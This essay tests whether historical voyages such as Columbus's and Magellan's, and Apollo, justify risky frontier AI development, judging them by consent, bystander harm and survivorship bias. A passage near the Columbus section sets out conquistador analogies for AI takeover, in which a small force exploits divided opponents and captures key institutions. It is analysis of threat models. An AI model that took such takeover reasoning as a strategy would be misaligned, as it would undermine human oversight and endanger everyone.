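# Voyages of exploration and spaceflight as analogies for developing frontier AI

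## The appeal to exploration in arguments about AI

The exploration analogy compares building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) with ocean voyages, polar expeditions and spaceflight. People who use it to defend fast AI development point out that explorers accepted grave danger, that their societies admired them for it, and that some achieved something great. Critics answer that the danger fell mainly on the people who went, and that the loss of a ship or capsule left everyone else alive. Both sides make claims about history that can be checked against what happened to particular expeditions and the people they met.

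Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and work on a physics problem, whereas older programs did one job each. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) describe the leading companies' stated goal as an AI able to do anything a human can do. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit at the pessimistic end of the field. They expect that machines far beyond human ability will quickly follow, act on goals of their own, and very likely have the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build such machines with anything like present methods.

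Some people who build AI share the worry, though with less confidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports the resignation in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but he doesn't share the fear and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction range from upwards of 10% to about 50%, which is Irving's (2026) figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

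People disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. The analogy with exploration matters to those who grant that the danger may be grave and want to go ahead anyway. Someone who thinks frontier AI is about as dangerous as ordinary software doesn't need the analogy to justify developing it.

### How exploration enters the debate

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the most open appeal to exploration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He professes belief in "exploring and claiming the technological frontier" and in "risk, in leaps into the unknown". He wants to channel the human drive to gain territory into building technology. He praises adventure, which for him includes "mapping uncharted territory, conquering dragons, and bringing home the spoils for our community". Among his "patron saints" is Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who argued in 1893 that the westward-moving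 frontier had formed the American character. Andreessen more or less extends Turner's argument by a century when he says that the physical frontier on Earth is closed while the technological one is wide open.

The manifesto's argument about danger relies little on exploration. Andreessen holds that slowing AI causes deaths, and he lists "existential risk" among the names of what he describes as a long campaign to demoralise society. He also attacks the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back from a new activity until they have good evidence that it is safe. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, read him as rejecting the familiar fears about AI entirely. In the adventure passage, the hero goes out, meets the dragon and brings treasure back for people who stayed at home, but Andreessen doesn't discuss ventures that endanger those people.

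Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, instead used Apollo to convey ambition and concentrated talent. In 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, he told an audience that the idea had been to create "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". According to IBTimes UK, he immediately added that the laboratory had more than a hundred research scientists with doctorates, all working on one goal. The comparison did not address whether DeepMind's work was dangerous, or to whom.

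Governments took up the comparison in 2025, mostly as a story about winning. The introduction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the phrase "Just like we won the space race" and calls victory in AI imperative for the United States and its allies (text as annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank). The winner would gain the power to set global standards, with economic and military benefits to follow. The Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is a programme to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and datasets into one AI platform for science. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes it as "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". According to Scientific American, Michael Kratsios, the president's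 science adviser, told reporters that it was the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo.

The most developed case for Apollo as a model is *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). It replies to people who prefer the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises the US Congress had recommended a Manhattan-style effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Chessen and Martell object that secrecy would create suspicion and concentrate power. They note that each programme consumed about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. Apollo, however, was public and civilian, and it involved schools and industry. Their plan includes safety research and rigorous testing,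 but they want to prevent serious accidents mainly because accidents would reduce public trust in the technology and slow its adoption, and they don't discuss who would be hurt.

The word "frontier" evokes exploration even in texts that don't mention ships or rockets. In policy documents, a frontier model is usually one of the strongest in existence. The Action Plan uses the word this way in its heading on "Frontier AI" and free speech, and in its instruction to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. But Trump also wrote in the plan that "a new frontier of scientific discovery lies before us", a line that GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reproduces, and in that line the frontier is a place. Readers can easily miss the shift between the two senses. A coastline exists before anyone maps it, and mapping it doesn't change how dangerous it is.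 Frontier AI systems, by contrast, exist only because companies make them, and those companies have considerable control over what they make and when.

People who want to slow AI development also use the word "frontier". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the proposal, Hassabis supported it more cautiously, and the White House resisted it. Vice President JD Vance rejected a slowdown and told Americans that they "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Vance was appealing to courage rather than exploration, though courage is the virtue that stories about explorers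 illustrate best.

Objections to the comparison have so far concentrated on the idea of a race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) grants that the space race sparked innovation but adds that victories in such races have not lasted long or meant much. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* raises the question of whether AI has a finish line. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) distinguished a commercial race with China, which he considered familiar, from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, complains that once AI is seen as the new Apollo, restraining the companies looks unpatriotic, "like blocking the Apollo program". According to *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the way a new technology is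 framed can affect its early development, the policy agenda and the force of the law, and disputes about AI already depend on "battles of analogies".

Most of these uses are rhetorical. Speakers invoke Apollo or the frontier to convey ambition, scale, openness or national pride, which are fair aims. But none of the sources discussed here (Andreessen, Hassabis, the White House, and Chessen and Martell) weighs the danger to the people aboard against the danger to everyone else, the comparison on which the critics base their objection. Testing the analogy therefore requires first building a version that could meet that objection.

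### The argument, reconstructed

What follows is a reconstruction. None of the advocates above sets the argument out in this form.

1. The great voyages, the polar expeditions and the Apollo programme exposed people to grave danger for the sake of large gains that nobody could be sure of beforehand.
2. Given what people knew at the time, it was right to let those ventures go ahead.
3. What made it right was that the possible gain was large and would spread well beyond the explorers, that nobody could remove the danger without giving up the venture, and that capable people were willing to face it.
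4. Frontier AI has those same features.
5. Frontier AI has no further feature that would make it wrong to go ahead.
6. Therefore it is right to let frontier AI go ahead, grave danger included.

This is a better argument than the slogans, partly because it doesn't assume that AI is safe. Premise 2 concerns what people knew when the ships left, so the argument doesn't rest on the explorers' luck. A few clear cases would be enough to support it, so not every expedition has to have been a good idea. The conclusion is also modest, since it permits proceeding without requiring anyone to hurry.

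A critic can object to the argument in two main ways. One is to accept that the old ventures were right but argue that premise 3 omits the reason, which is that most of the people in danger had agreed to be there and nobody else stood to lose much. This objection depends on a fairly favorable account of the explorers. The other is to challenge premise 2, because some celebrated voyages did terrible harm to people who had no part in them and so were perhaps not acceptable. Nobody can raise both objections against the same voyage, and which one applies depends on the facts of each case.

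Defenders have some support for premises 4 and 5. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is transformative but normal, like electricity and the internet, and that it is a mistake to treat it as something like a separate species. If that is right, the worst outcomes can mostly be ruled out and premise 5 looks easy to defend. But premise 1 then has little counterpart in AI. A technology that resembles electricity needs the kind of defence people gave of electricity, and the bravery of polar explorers is irrelevant to that. The exploration argument is only worth making if AI is much more dangerous than electricity, which is also when premise 5 is hardest to defend.

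### When an analogy carries a judgment across

An argument by analogy takes two cases that share some features and concludes that a judgment true of one is also true of the other. Since any two things share some features, the argument succeeds only if the shared features are the ones that made the judgment correct in the first case, and the second case has no other feature that makes the judgment wrong there.

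Suppose a climber goes up a cliff without a rope, and a coach driver takes a mountain road much too fast with forty passengers asleep behind him. Both are highly skilled and calm, and both run a one-in-a-hundred chance of going over the edge. Despite these similarities, most people who would leave the climber alone would want the driver arrested. They tolerate the climb because the climber knowingly risks his own life, not because of his skill or nerve.

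Martin and Halina show how to test such a comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They warn that people who invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo "borrow the authority—and implications of success" of those episodes. To check whether this is justified, they identify five conditions that made the bomb project succeed: the basic physics was already in place, the technical problem was well defined, an unusual number of the world's experts had ended up in one country, a wealthy state paid about $30 billion in today's money, and fear of a German bomb motivated the work. They conclude that none of these conditions properly applies to AI.

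They were writing around 2019, and at least their point about money is out of date because the facts behind the analogy have changed. They saw no AI project with funding close to the Manhattan Project's, but by 2025 Chessen and Martell thought that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027.

More importantly, Martin and Halina were asking whether a crash programme would work, and money and settled science matter a great deal to that. The size of the budget has little bearing on whether a group of people is entitled to take a particular risk. Even if Hassabis is right that DeepMind resembled Apollo in its concentration of talent, that doesn't show whether the two are alike in what they put at stake.

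### Five tests for every case

Five questions cover the features that seem to matter in judging a dangerous venture acceptable. They apply to each historical case and then to frontier AI.

1. Who was exposed? The crew are those who go on a venture and are directly exposed to its dangers. A bystander is anyone exposed to those dangers without taking part, such as a family living under a flight path or the inhabitants of a coast where a ship lands.
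2. Who consented? Informed consent is agreement to run a risk by someone who knows how large it is and is free to refuse. A sailor whose captain has lied to him about the distance has not given it, and neither has a prisoner who must choose between the ship and the gallows. Exposing other people to a danger they did not choose is risk imposition.
3. Could everyone else survive the worst outcome? The question concerns the worst thing that could happen, however unlikely. At the far end lies an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
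4. Was the harm bounded? Bounded harm has a known limit, even in the worst case, that leaves most people and institutions intact. This is a stricter demand than survival. An epidemic that killed half a continent would leave humanity alive and would still be nowhere near bounded.
5. Who gained? People who face a danger and share in the prize are betting with their own stake. When the prize goes to a king or to shareholders and the danger goes to somebody else, the bet is with other people's.

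Answering these questions can show whether a famous expedition was acceptable for reasons that would also cover AI, but the answers don't add up to a score. Every day, people tolerate some risk from traffic and from aircraft overhead, so a venture that endangers bystanders is not automatically wrong. Each question needs to be asked about both what the people in charge knew beforehand and what then happened, because the two answers can differ greatly.

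### Hindsight and the choice of examples

Hindsight distorts judgements of exploration, partly because people judge a gamble by its result. If two captains take equally sound ships into the same storm with the same chart, and one gets through while the other drowns, people will remember the survivor as bold and the other as reckless, though both made the same decision on the same evidence. A captain who had a one in ten chance of losing the ship at departure took that risk even if the ship came home. The result is some evidence of what the odds were, but a single safe return is very weak evidence.

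The other distortion comes from which ventures people remember. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 expeditions set out and 25 succeed. All 25 successes become famous, along with 15 failures that make good stories. A reader who knows only these 40 expeditions would put the success rate at about 62%, when it was 25%. Advocates who cite Apollo are drawing on a similarly skewed sample. Critics can be selective too, by recalling only expeditions that killed no one outside the crew.

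*AI risk and survivorship bias* makes a related criticism of another of Andreessen's essays, in which he treats the fear that technology will destroy its makers as an old myth, going back to Prometheus. The implied argument is that earlier fears came to nothing, so this one probably will too. The paper concludes only that a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and that nobody should assume safety or danger without further reasons.

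When a danger could kill everyone, selection is complete, because nobody would survive a failure to record it. The titles of two pieces from the autumn of 2026, Irving's essay and The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), refer to this problem. A civilisation that takes ten gambles, each with a 1% chance of killing everybody, has about a 90% chance of surviving them all. If the chance is 10% per gamble, that figure drops to about 35%. In both cases, any surviving historian will record ten gambles and no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from the fact that they survived, but on any view this list of outcomes is the same at either level of risk. Anyone who wants to tell the two apart has to study near misses and the ways the danger could have come about.

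## Columbus's crossing of 1492 and what followed in the Americas

Christopher Columbus sailed in 1492 on a calculation that was badly wrong. He wanted to reach Asia by going west across the Atlantic, and he believed that Japan lay about 3,700 km beyond the Canary Islands. The generally accepted figure was closer to 20,000 km, as Wood (2018), in *Christopher Columbus and the surprising future of AI*, recounts. (Some historians put Columbus's own figure at 2,400 nautical miles, or about 4,400 km, which makes little difference.)

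Columbus underestimated the width of the ocean partly because of two mistakes. The astronomer known in Europe as Alfraganus had given the length of one degree of the Earth's circumference in Arabic miles of about 1,830 metres. Columbus read them as Italian miles of about 1,480 metres, which reduced his estimate of the circumference by nearly a fifth. He also trusted the ancient geographer Marinus of Tyre, who had estimated that Europe and Asia spanned 225 of the globe's 360 degrees, while most scholars accepted 180.

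The experts who rejected Columbus's plan knew the Earth was round, contrary to the popular story. King John II of Portugal put the plan to his advisers around 1484, and they said the real distance was about four times what Columbus claimed, which was roughly right. A Spanish committee came to the same view a few years later, and in January 1492 a council under Queen Isabella's confessor still found the plan implausible.

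Rivalry with Portugal changed the outcome. In 1488 Bartolomeu Dias returned to Lisbon after rounding the southern tip of Africa. This gave Portugal an eastern sea route, so it no longer needed a doubtful western one. Spain had no eastern route. Luis de Santángel, a royal official, finally won Isabella over by arguing that Columbus would take his idea elsewhere, an argument that did not depend on the distance to Japan. He also offered to help find the money.

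Three ships left the Canaries on 6 September 1492. On 10 October Columbus had to face down sailors who wanted to go home, and early on 12 October a lookout saw an island in the Bahamas. The fleet was by then some 5,700 km from the Canaries, already past the point where Columbus had expected to find Japan. At the same pace, reaching Japan would have taken another three months. Columbus had underestimated the distance, and the crews survived because a continent he didn't know about lay in the way. He was also lucky to cross in hurricane season without meeting a hurricane.

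Reaching land didn't make Columbus's reasoning any better, but there is a stronger defence of the people who paid for the voyage. It needed about as much cash as a hundred sailors then earned in a year, and Martín Alonso Pinzón, a local shipowner, reportedly lent a third of it, half a million maravedís. Columbus would get his titles and his tenth of the revenue only if he succeeded, and according to his son the monarchs doubted that he would come back. A sensible ruler could take such a small gamble while thinking that Columbus had miscalculated. There were rumours of islands to the west, and in 1486 John II of Portugal had licensed a now little-known Flemish captain, Ferdinand van Olmen, to look for a western route at his own expense.

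So the bet may have been prudent for the Crown, for reasons that had little to do with Columbus's own. But that judgement is only about money, and leaves out the sailors, who could have died, and anyone who might be living across the Atlantic.

### The men who went

The most careful list of the crew has 87 certain names and 19 doubtful ones. Most sailors around Palos, the port of departure, refused at first to go with a foreigner they didn't know. Columbus had royal permission to recruit from the prisons and got four men that way, a murderer and three friends who had helped him escape from jail. The others signed up freely after Pinzón joined, because they trusted him. They may not have understood the danger, since the plan underestimated the distance by a factor of about five. According to an old story, Columbus also kept a false log to hide from them how far they had sailed, but some modern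 scholars think this rests on a misunderstanding about his units.

On Christmas Day the *Santa María* ran aground off Hispaniola, the island of present-day Haiti and the Dominican Republic. A local chief helped rescue the crew and cargo. Columbus built a fort from the wreck, named it La Navidad and left 39 men there. When he returned in November 1493, the fort was a burnt ruin and all the men were dead. Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, attributes most of the deaths to the Taíno, the island's people, and the rest to hunger and disease. Two of the Spaniards had apparently formed a murderous gang in search of gold and women, and a chief named Caonabo retaliated.

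The 39 were about two in five of those who had sailed. If nothing more had happened, the critics would be more or less right that the danger of exploration falls on the people who go.

### The people on the islands

Columbus spent three months among the islands on his first voyage. His men fought one skirmish, wounding two islanders, and he carried several people off to Spain. On the day he landed, he wrote that the inhabitants ought to make good servants. The textbook chapter *Columbus' Discovery (1492)* reproduces another passage from his diary, in which he remarks that fifty men would be enough to dominate them.

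Cook thinks the first voyage had little immediate effect on health in the Caribbean, because few Europeans came and they met only coastal people. The one exception he makes is an effect on Europe. The returning sailors probably brought syphilis there, and it became an epidemic among people who had never been near the ships.

The second voyage, in 1493, took 17 ships and about 1,500 people, and Cook dates the major biological changes from its arrival. Historians still argue about which diseases came with it. Francisco Guerra at first blamed swine influenza from eight sows that the fleet had loaded in the Canaries, and later emphasised typhus. Cook, drawing on copies of Columbus's letters that surfaced in a bookseller's hands in the 1980s, raises the possibility that Taíno interpreters had smallpox when they boarded ship for the journey home. Columbus had taken them to Spain on the first voyage,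 and they may have carried the disease back to their own island.

By 1514 Spanish officials could count only 25,303 native people on Hispaniola, whom the Crown had shared out as labourers among 733 settlers. Only 1,592 of the native people were young children, too few to sustain the population.

Nobody knows how many people lived on Hispaniola in 1492. Estimates run from 60,000 to more than 8 million. Many start from the figures of Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who wanted to protect the survivors and put the population as high as about 4 million. Las Casas arrived only in 1502, and Cook does not trust his numbers.

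Ancient DNA has recently given historians a way to estimate the Caribbean's pre-contact population without relying on Spanish witnesses. In a small population most people are distant cousins, so their DNA contains many long matching stretches. In *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, Fernandes, Sirak, Ringbauer and colleagues (2020) used such stretches in remains from across the region to estimate the effective population size, roughly the number of people in an idealised population that would show the same degree of relatedness. They got about 3,100 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together, with a plausible range of 1,530 to 8,150. The actual population is usually three times the effective size and can be ten times, so they concluded that estimates in the hundreds of thousands were too high. The Florida Museum's *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people* gives 10,000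 to 50,000 for the two islands. Fernlund argues for about 30,000 on Hispaniola in *The Myth of Millions*, an essay openly hostile to the high counts.

These figures fit badly with the Spanish ones. A census of 1508 found 60,000 native people on Hispaniola, twice Fernlund's total for 1492. If his total is right, the 25,303 counted in 1514 would mean that two decades of sickness and forced labour had killed relatively few people. Colonists had been importing captives from other islands, which explains some of the gap, and the 1508 census may be wrong. But the genetic estimate is an average over about twenty generations before the sampled people lived, so it could miss a late rise in numbers. I would not put much weight on any single figure for the island. Whichever figure is right, the island's native people almost disappeared within two generations, and Fernandes and colleagues themselves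 call the devastation indisputable.

### The hemisphere, and the argument over the count

The most widely cited total for the Americas comes from Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. They collected 119 published estimates, sorted them into seven regions, and added the regional figures together in every possible combination. The middle result was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of all the results lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they took the median of earlier estimates, six million. The difference is 54.5 million people, or 90% of the population. (Press accounts such as Pruitt (2019) give 56 million.)

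Koch and colleagues included every earlier study without judging its quality. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) objects that the middle of a set of guesses is still a guess. It also argues that the estimates skew high, because later headcounts set a rough minimum and nothing sets a maximum. In Amazonia the high and low figures come from rival theories about whether people farmed large areas, and a figure halfway between them may well fit neither theory. The essay concludes that the population is uncertain by a factor of 20.

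That factor comes from particular regions, such as the United States and Canada, where estimates run from 0.9 to 18 million. Errors in different regions can partly cancel, so the total for the hemisphere should be somewhat less uncertain. But they won't cancel if the same people make the same mistake everywhere, which seems to happen. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns's estimates are near the top of the range in region after region, and Ángel Rosenblat's are near the bottom. Treating the regional errors as independent therefore makes the total look more precise than it is.

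Other estimates vary widely. Dobyns proposed 90 to 112.5 million, which few researchers would accept, according to Newson (1993). Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino*, suggests 30 or 40 million at contact and fewer than ten million by the early 1600s. Even his figures imply a loss of more than 20 million people. Genetic evidence from southern Mexico also points to a severe collapse. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* estimates that the effective population size fell from about 94,000 before contact to 4,800 about 200 years ago, although it sampled only 33 people and its margins of error are wide.

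Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics. A new disease in a population without immunity often killed about 30% of it. Eight such diseases, each killing 30% of the people still alive, would leave about 6% of the original population. War, slavery and famine added to the deaths, both directly and by leaving too few people to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest.

Livi Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, gives those other causes more weight, pointing out that contemporaries listed disease alongside forced labour, war and the break-up of communities. Domenici (2008), in *Recensione a Il dittico americano di Massimo Livi Bacci*, summarises him as arguing that most of the Taíno collapse came before the first smallpox epidemic, and that the main causes were the hunt for gold and forced labour. Cook's evidence of possible smallpox in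 1493 complicates that account without refuting it.

### How much of this belongs to the voyage of 1492

The dispute over causes affects how much of the harm to attribute to the first crossing. Contact alone was enough to spread disease, and Portuguese captains were already exploring the Atlantic, so somebody else would probably have crossed within a generation if Columbus had not. His voyage brought the epidemics forward, but nobody in 1492 knew about germs or that a continent lay in the way, so it is hard to blame the voyage's backers for failing to foresee them. The planners of Apollo's quarantine did know about germs, and feared that lunar ones might do something similar on Earth.

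Officials repeatedly chose to impose forced labour. Juan Mosquera, an inspector who had come to Hispaniola in 1502, told an inquiry in 1517 that he had seen native people distributed among the settlers three times, and that these distributions had done much harm. The conquests of Mexico and Peru came later, under other commanders. A different colonial policy would have saved many lives even after the diseases arrived, though nobody can say how many.

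Columbus's first voyage, however, was already partly a project of conquest. The contract of April 1492 made him viceroy and governor of any land he claimed for the Crown. Castile had been conquering the Canary Islands in the previous decade, and he took on his last supplies there. Before the second voyage, the monarchs told him to treat the Caribbean islanders kindly, but they were also sending 1,500 people to settle on the islanders' land. Nobody in 1492 could have foreseen the scale of what followed, but the possibility that people would lose their land and freedom was close to being part of the plan.

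The hundred or so men who sailed took the risk knowingly, or half knowingly, but they also exposed tens of millions of bystanders to it without their knowledge. Columbus, the Crown and the settlers stood to gain. The benefits eventually spread much further, as the defenders' argument requires, but few reached the people who were harmed.

Humanity could survive the worst the voyage might bring, since most people lived in Europe, Asia and Africa. But the harm was not bounded in the stricter sense, because it destroyed the Aztec and Inca states and most of the population of two continents. It may also have affected the climate. Koch and colleagues compiled their population figures to test whether forest regrowing on abandoned fields had removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to help cool the planet. They think it had, though earlier modelling gave mixed results.

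A defender of rapid AI development can drop Columbus as an example, since they need only a few good cases and might find them elsewhere. They could then no longer cite the discovery of America as proof that boldness is rewarded. Critics, for their part, can't claim that explorers always endangered mainly themselves, because that is false of Columbus's voyage, the most famous one.

### Columbus in the argument about AI

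Wood's July 2018 essay compares people who thought human-level AI was many decades away with the experts who rejected Columbus. Wood accepts that the experts were right about the distance to Asia. He also thinks the AI sceptics were very likely right that the methods of the day would not reach human-level AI, but that they would be wrong to infer that nothing important lay closer. Researchers might find what he calls an "Artificial Unexpected Intelligence", which would fall short of human-level AI but still change history.

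This forecast has held up well. Within five years, millions of people were using general-purpose language models, which closely match Wood's description. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since there was only one Columbus and there are scores of AI projects. An unexpected kind of AI could also speed up the search for the next one, whereas reaching the Bahamas could not speed up Columbus's search.

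Wood is writing about how much experts can foresee, and none of this is a defence of taking risks. His essay also mentions the epidemics, the genocide and the slave trade. Any use of the story to defend a gamble has to account for the people living across the Atlantic, whom the experts of 1492 overlooked along with the land.

Other writers put humanity in the place of those people. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might turn out for us much as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. The same comparison is now common in discussions of AI. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, develops it through the cases of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that a group can take over the world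 only if it starts with, or quickly acquires, more power than everyone else combined. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

A 2026 catalogue of thirteen ways superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could go wrong uses Cortés and Pizarro again and adds the British colonisation of Australia. The catalogue claims that such a system could take control by capturing a few important institutions, and that it would not have to hate anyone to do so.

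The comparison is most useful for showing how a small force can win. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Those allies had their own quarrel with the Aztecs and presumably thought they were using him. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled over them too. People who rely on outnumbering an AI system, or on switching it off together, are assuming a unity that the peoples of Mexico did not have.

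Smallpox killed many on all sides during the war in Mexico and had weakened Peru before Pizarro arrived. Critics told Kokotajlo that it explained more of the conquests than Spanish skill did. He replied that Afonso had no such help from disease. They answered that Afonso took ports and did not conquer civilisations, which seems a fair point. Without the epidemics, the evidence that a few hundred clever strangers can bring down an empire is much weaker. An AI system might have some other advantage as large as smallpox, but that claim needs its own argument.

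The conquistadors also arrived with human appetites for gold, land and labour. Whether an advanced AI would want similar things is one of the main questions in dispute, and the history of Cortés can't settle it. If an AI did want power and could do all the work itself, it would lack one reason the Spanish had to keep people alive, which would make things worse for us. The Spanish needed native workers, and they held the inquiry of 1517 into the survival of the Taíno partly because the colony was running out of workers.

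The largest difference is that the Taíno had no say in whether Columbus's ships were built. AI companies are developing their systems within the societies those systems will affect, under laws that people there can change, and they can test a system before releasing it. Because humans decide whether to go ahead, the companies are in Columbus's position, but everyone, including their own staff, is also in the position of the Taíno.

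Small groups of invaders often lose, though the famous conquests make this easy to forget. At La Navidad, thirty-nine men with a fort tried to keep a foothold among a much larger population, and within a year they were all dead. But defeating them did not save the Taíno, because seventeen more ships were already coming. Stopping one dangerous AI system would likewise give only temporary protection if other developers went on building new ones.

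## Magellan's expedition of 1519 to 1522: the crew's losses and the backers' return

Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain in Spanish service, left Spain in September 1519 with five ships to find a western route to the Moluccas, the Indonesian islands where cloves grew. He died on the way, and in September 1522 Juan Sebastián Elcano brought one ship, the *Victoria*, home from the first voyage round the world. Defenders of the exploration argument should find this a more promising case than Columbus's voyage, which ruined peoples who had no part in it, because most of the danger here seems to have been to those on board.

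The death rate on Magellan's expedition was terrible, but a good deal lower than the popular story of almost total losses suggests, because most of the men who got home did not come back on the *Victoria*. National Geographic's *240 men started Magellan voyage around world only 18 finished it* gives the usual figures in its title, and a reader could easily conclude from them that more than nine in ten of the men died.

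### How many died

Fernández Morente (2023), in *Los hombres de la primera vuelta al mundo*, combined seven crew lists from the archives in Seville. She counts 245 men, though her categories add up to 247, the same total as in Fundación Disenso's *La primera vuelta al mundo* (2022). Levesque's older *Magellan's crews* (1992) lists 265 and allows for as many as 280. Eighteen men came home on the *Victoria*. Twelve more followed after the Portuguese had held them in the Cape Verde Islands, four from the *Trinidad* returned years later, and 55 had already come back on the *San Antonio*, so 89 returned in all. Of the rest, 129 died and 29 deserted, were captured or disappeared.

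Most of the confusion about the crew's losses comes from the *San Antonio*. In November 1520, in the strait that now bears Magellan's name, the ship's pilot, Esteban Gómez, wanted to return to Spain for more food before going on, but Magellan thought two or three months' rations would be enough. Gómez and his allies overpowered their captain, Magellan's cousin, and sailed back to Spain.

| Who is counted | Men | Known dead | Dead, fled or missing |
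|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sailed | 247 | 129 (52%) | 158 (64%) |
| Leaving out the 55 who returned on the *San Antonio* | 192 | 129 (67%) | 158 (82%) |

The top row shows the chances a recruit faced in Seville, since he could not have known which ship would turn back. The bottom row is closer to what happened to the men who stayed with the expedition. The figures in the right-hand column are too high to be death rates, because some of the missing men survived. Gonzalo de Vigo, a ship's boy, deserted in the Mariana Islands in 1522, and the next Spanish expedition picked him up there.

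### What killed them

Levesque breaks the losses down by stage. His total is too high by the newer counts, but the proportions are still useful. By his figures, fights with islanders and pirates killed about 40 men, and hunger and disease killed perhaps 60 on three long passages: the Pacific crossing, the *Victoria*'s voyage home, and the *Trinidad*'s failed attempt to recross the Pacific.

The Pacific crossing went badly because Magellan, like the geographers of his day, did not know how big the ocean was. He expected to cross it in a few days, but the ships took 108 days to reach the Philippines. Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian who kept a journal of the voyage, wrote that the men ate sawdust, rats, the leather that protected the rigging, and powdered biscuit full of grubs. Nineteen men died, and many more fell ill with scurvy.

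Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the human body cannot make. After two or three months without it, gums swell, old wounds reopen and people begin to bleed internally. Columbus was at sea for only five weeks in 1492, too short for scurvy to develop. Magellan and several of his officers stayed healthy, possibly because they ate preserved quince. The accounts translated in *Magellan's ships and their contents* (Levesque, 1992) show that the fleet spent 5,779 maravedís on quince paste and 590,000 on wine. The backers could have afforded to protect everyone against scurvy, but nobody understood the disease or knew that quince might help.

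That danger was of the kind the defenders' argument requires, because in 1519 nobody could have removed it except by staying at home. But much of the violence was avoidable, since the expedition could have reached the Moluccas without it. At Port St Julian in Patagonia, three Spanish captains rebelled against Magellan. His men stabbed one to death and beheaded another, and he marooned the third along with a priest. In April 1521 he attacked the island of Mactan, in the Philippines, because its people would not submit, although he had royal orders to treat the inhabitants of new lands well. The islanders killed him and at least six of his men. A few days later the ruler of nearby Cebu, until then an ally, invited the officers to a feast, where his men killed 27 of the guests.

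The two remaining ships reached the Moluccas in November 1521 and loaded cloves. The *Trinidad* then sprang a leak, and the *Victoria* left without it under Elcano. He had to sail through the half of the world that Spain had conceded to Portugal, so he could not safely stop for food. His senior officers still wanted to stay near the coast of Asia, because the *Victoria* was leaking too and they feared sinking more than capture. Elcano overruled them and sailed far south into the open Indian Ocean, where the men lived on rice boiled in seawater.

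When the ship stopped at the Cape Verde Islands, the Portuguese discovered the deception and seized the 13 people who had gone ashore. Elcano escaped with 22 people aboard, some of them sick, according to Armada (2022), the Spanish navy's account. One of them died before the ship reached Spain.

The *Trinidad*'s captain, Gonzalo Gómez de Espinosa, chose to return across the Pacific because he considered that route more conservative, but it turned out much worse. Levesque counts 47 men on the *Victoria* when it left the Moluccas, 30 of whom eventually got home. Of the 54 who stayed with the *Trinidad*, only four or five did, after storms, disease and years in Portuguese captivity. Elcano, the *Victoria*'s captain, is famous partly because his gamble worked, but neither captain had much evidence about which route was safer.

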